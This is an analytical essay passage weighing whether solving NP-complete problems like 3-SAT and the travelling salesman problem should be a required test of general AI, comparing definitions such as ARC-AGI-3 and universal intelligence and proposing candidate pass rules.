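Blocks World is the only one of the four puzzles with an NP-hard version here, and only when the plan must be the shortest. Shojaee and colleagues asked for the shortest plan but accepted any valid one. Lawsen noted that a model following the instructions was therefore attempting a harder problem than the one they graded. River crossing with three pairs has at most 128 arrangements of six people and a boat on two banks. A computer can check them all almost instantly, so NP-completeness can't explain a failure at that size.

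Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". Skill did not carry over reliably even among these puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, but in the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs it typically went wrong by the fourth or fifth crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer river-crossing puzzles in training. If so, the scores partly measure how familiar each puzzle was, and a different choice of four puzzles could have made the models look much stronger or weaker.

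## Should solving NP-complete problems be a required test of general AI?

A system must pass a required test to count as generally intelligent, but passing may not be enough, just as passing an eye test is not enough to get a driving licence. The success of tiny puzzle-solving networks therefore does not settle whether a general AI should have to solve puzzles too. That depends on what "general AI" means, and four well-known proposals give different answers, though none requires solving NP-complete problems in the worst case.

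### What existing definitions ask for

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It adds up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ. V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ.

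Some of these environments reward the agent for satisfying 3-SAT formulas, but an agent that fails them loses only their share of the total score. That share falls much more slowly than the difficulty rises. In binary, 500 takes six more digits to write than 5, so going from five variables to 500 might divide the share by 2⁶, or 64, while the number of possible assignments rises from 32 to about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. The definition also doesn't count computing time, so an agent that tried every assignment would score as well as one with a fast method.

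Other weights would make puzzles count for more or less, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the current ones. Building a test from the measure is also not straightforward, because a computer can only approach the exact value in the limit, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

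François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the foundation Chollet co-founded, defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The test consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score for a level depends on the number of actions in the human baseline divided by the number the player takes, with the result squared. If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 25 gets (20/25)², or 64 per cent.

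A player therefore has to plan well enough to match people, but does not have to find the shortest plan. The designers create difficulty by combining several rules, and they call a game that scales up one rule an "anti-pattern", which would exclude a series of ever larger 3-SAT formulas. The scoring penalises brute force only when the system tries out moves in the game. Reasoning and tool calls do not count as actions, so a system that had worked out the rules could search through millions of plans internally without lowering its score.

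In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that rate systems by how well they perform and how broad their abilities are. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the team judges a system by what it can do, not how it does it, prefers tasks with real-world value, and expects general systems to learn new skills. The levels have no fixed list of tasks, so combinatorial problems are allowed but not required. Scheduling a hospital's nurses would probably qualify as a task with real-world value, but solving a bare formula might not.

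*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces Google DeepMind's table, which classes the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", meaning that they match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but only at one kind of task. Concorde would presumably count as narrow too, however large the travelling salesman problems it solves. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), adds a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that a general system should match.

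*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to requiring an AI to solve combinatorial problems. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities worth 10 per cent each. Planning is worth one per cent of the total. The example planning task is a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, counting each travel day for both cities. The traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and the only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities.

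London must therefore come in the middle and Bucharest last, because of the friend. The plan is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. This kind of puzzle is NP-complete when the number of cities is not fixed, because it includes deciding whether direct flights allow a route that visits every city once, but three cities have only six possible orders.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) emphasises that this kind of definition requires parity across all abilities. A system that scored 99 per cent and failed only at planning would therefore not count as AGI. GPT-5 got the point for planning, but scored 57 per cent overall and zero for storing long-term memories.

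| Definition | Role of hard combinatorial problems | Relevant sense of "solve" |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Allowed, among infinitely many environments | Depends on the environment |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Absent as a separate requirement | Good-enough solving, compared with people |
| Levels of AGI | Allowed if the task is useful | Depends on the task |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Small ones required, for one per cent of the score | Limited exact solving |

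### The case for requiring them

One advantage of testing AI on NP-complete problems is that answers are easy to check, whereas judges may disagree about whether a conversation shows understanding. But developers can use the same automatic checks to train their models. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models can automate a field when they have enough knowledge of it and an exact measure of correctness. If so, scores on NP-complete problems will tend to overstate how well models do at work that nobody can check automatically.

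Examiners can also make NP-complete problems as hard as they like by adding variables, without needing new ideas. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) calls inverse problems, such as inferring what lies underground from surface measurements, "quintessential to (artificial) intelligence". Some inverse problems are easy to compute in one direction and extremely hard to reverse, and NP-complete problems have a similar asymmetry.

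An examiner could make a 3-SAT test harder by moving from 50 variables to 100. This would be an advantage, because other tests quickly become too easy. The best models scored below one per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, and the foundation is now designing a successor to the test. However, a system that solves larger 3-SAT formulas has shown that it can search further, not that it has become more general.

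A program can also generate 3-SAT formulas that nobody has seen before, which makes them hard to memorise. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* points out that the textbook and contest problems in most coding tests, by contrast, may already appear in the models' training data, along with their solutions.

But a new 3-SAT formula is still the same kind of task. ARC-AGI-3 treats two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. Two 3-SAT formulas would fail this check, because if a backtracking program takes 50 lines, one copy solves both formulas, while two copies take 100 lines. A test that drew on many kinds of problem, each in unfamiliar wording, would be better because the system would have to work out what each problem was.

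The argument from ordinary work seems to me the most persuasive of the four, because an assistant that could not fit appointments into a week would lack an ability most adults have.

That supports testing whether an AI can plan well enough on problems of ordinary size, but it gives no reason to require exact answers on large instances, which people rarely produce at work without a computer.

### The case against

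A demanding version of the test could not define human-level intelligence, because most adults would fail it. Hardly anyone could solve a 50-variable formula near the critical ratio in a few minutes. One reply is that general AI should exceed human ability, as Yampolskiy's definition of a general agent implies. This position is coherent, but Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject it for their own definition, which compares a system with one well-educated person rather than with everyone's combined skills.

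A second objection is that a SAT solver would pass the test, although it cannot hold a conversation. This shows that passing does not prove general intelligence. *AI Evaluation* (2014) explains that tasks are measuring instruments, while abilities are constructs that researchers infer from them, so success at one task need not show a broad ability. But the test could still be one of many required tests, because the solver would fail the others. ARC Prize treats its own test this way in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, where it expects a future AGI to be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 but does not regard a top score as proof of AGI.

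The pass mark is harder to defend, because whether a typical person passes depends on where the examiner sets it. In the experiment by Franco and colleagues, people got 87 per cent of yes/no questions about five-variable formulas right. On an exam of 20 such questions, someone with that accuracy would have an 89 per cent chance of getting at least 16 right, a 51 per cent chance of getting at least 18, and a six per cent chance of getting all 20, assuming their errors are independent.

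Examiners could set the pass mark by testing people, but they would still have to choose whom to test and what to count. Each game in ARC-AGI-3 was given to ten members of the public and kept if at least two solved every level. The ARC-AGI-3 statement that humans can solve all the games could therefore be true even if most people failed some of them.

Finally, developers can train a model for the test. Li and colleagues deliberately trained a model on NP-hard problems, and it improved far more on those than on other subjects. This can also happen less openly. During a test, Gemini 3's reasoning used the number code that ARC puzzles assign to colours, although the prompt did not mention it. The ARC designers take this as strong evidence that its training data included a lot of ARC material.

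Engineering can also raise scores. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system for the ARC competitions around an open language model. It scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3, which Frieder credits to many separate design and training choices. The scores are impressive, but they partly reflect the engineer's skill.

Secret test problems that differ from the public ones are a partial remedy, and ARC-AGI-3 uses them. This would be harder to do with 3-SAT, because its rules are public and every formula has the same form. Examiners could instead keep the wording and the type of problem secret.

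### Which tools should the system have?

Whether to allow tools during the test is a separate dispute from whether to require the test. A fair comparison would give people and models similar tools.

| Aids | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Works in the head | Answers without written reasoning |
| Writing | Pencil and paper | Written reasoning or notes |
| Computer | Laptop with a solver | Code interpreter with a solver |

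Even these pairs are unequal. A model that writes 128,000 tokens produces roughly 96,000 words, which a person writing by hand at 20 words a minute would need 80 hours to write. But a person remembers what happened earlier in a test, while a model may keep only the notes that the testing software, or harness, passes to it.

That difference had a large effect on ARC-AGI-3 scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-6.2 Astra, from 70.3 to 100 per cent. Preserving a model's reasoning seems more like letting a person remember than handing them a calculator, so the higher scores are arguably the fairer comparison.

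In another ARC-AGI-3 experiment, Astra used a code interpreter to write its own search programs, including one that solved mazes and one that predicted the movements of patrols. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses designed for the test but accepts general settings that every user of a model can choose. Excluding test-specific harnesses makes sense because their gains may not carry over to other tasks. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Chollet's distinction doesn't clearly settle whether a model may use a SAT solver on 3-SAT, because SAT solvers are available to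 everyone but were built to solve exactly these formulas.

The case for allowing a solver is that competent adults use computers at work. Regan's *Human-Computer Complementarity* describes people as "shallow but broad" and computers as "deeper but narrow", and reports that at events between 2005 and 2008, people working with chess programs outperformed the same programs playing alone. A language model can work with a solver in a similar way, with the model deciding what to search for and the solver doing the searching.

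A test that allows tools would mostly measure the skills that come before the search, which are closer to general intelligence than searching is. A ban on tools would also be hard to enforce. The ARC designers give models no tools for official scores, but acknowledge that a company's model could be using them without the designers' knowledge.

### Three candidate rules

Each sense of "solve" suggests a different rule.

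1. **Worst-case solving.** The system must decide every 3-SAT formula correctly in polynomial time.
2. **Limited exact solving.** The system must answer at least 16 of 20 yes/no questions about five-variable formulas correctly, with 110 seconds for each.
3. **Good-enough solving.** The system must find tours of 50-city maps that are on average at most 15 per cent longer than the shortest.

No person would pass a test that required solving every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Today's clause-learning solvers would fail it too, whether or not P equals NP, because Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of proof they produce grows exponentially for pigeonhole formulas. Unaided language models would also fail if P and NP are different. No finite exam could show that a system met the requirement, so the examiners would need a mathematical proof.

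A typical person usually passes rule 2, while someone who guesses has a 0.6 per cent chance. A SAT solver passes almost instantly once somebody has put the formulas into its format. A leading current model would very probably pass without tools, since five-variable formulas are far smaller than those GPT-5 and other models struggled with. If the formulas had 500 variables, people and unaided models would fail, but a good solver, or a model that could call one, would usually pass if it had several hours per formula.

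The typical person could meet the 15 per cent limit in rule 3, because the students Sajedinia and colleagues tested drew tours of 50 cities that were on average 12.6 per cent longer than the shortest tour. The typical student would fail if the limit were 10 per cent. A SAT solver would again need somebody to translate each map into formulas. Concorde would pass easily if given a list of distances, so this rule does not exclude narrow programs either.

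A current model could pass rule 3 by writing a short program that builds a tour and keeps reordering it to remove detours. It is less clear whether the model would pass by reasoning alone. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) notes that a greedy method matched or beat most of the models that Duchnowski and colleagues tested. Those models are now old. The experiment also included no people, so it cannot show whether the models would have reached a pass mark based on human performance.

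| Rule | Average person | SAT solver | Current model, no tools | Current model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every formula, in polynomial time | Fails | Fails | Fails if P ≠ NP | No known way to pass |
| 2. Five variables | Usually passes | Passes | Very probably passes | Passes |
| 2, raised to 500 variables | Fails | Usually passes, given hours | Almost certainly fails | Usually passes, given hours |
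| 3. Tours of 50 cities | Passes on average | Needs somebody to translate the map | Unclear | Passes |

Rule 1 excludes every known candidate, and the 500-variable version of rule 2 excludes people but admits a program that can do nothing else. The five-variable version and rule 3 are more reasonable, but only as part of a broader set of tests. Rule 3 is closer to ordinary planning, and stating it in everyday language would also test whether the system could recognise and formulate the problem.

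Examiners would still have to decide how much failing the test should lower a system's overall score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every area, so strength in one cannot fully make up for an extreme weakness in another. If combinatorial problems were added as an eleventh ability to the ten that Hendrycks and colleagues use, a system with full marks on the ten and zero on the new one would have an ordinary average of 91 per cent. Its geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, would be zero.

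An automatic veto seems too harsh for a test this specific. A blind adult might be unable to draw a tour on a printed map, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. An examiner would give them the distances in another form or set a different planning problem. A machine that failed rule 3 should get the same second chance.
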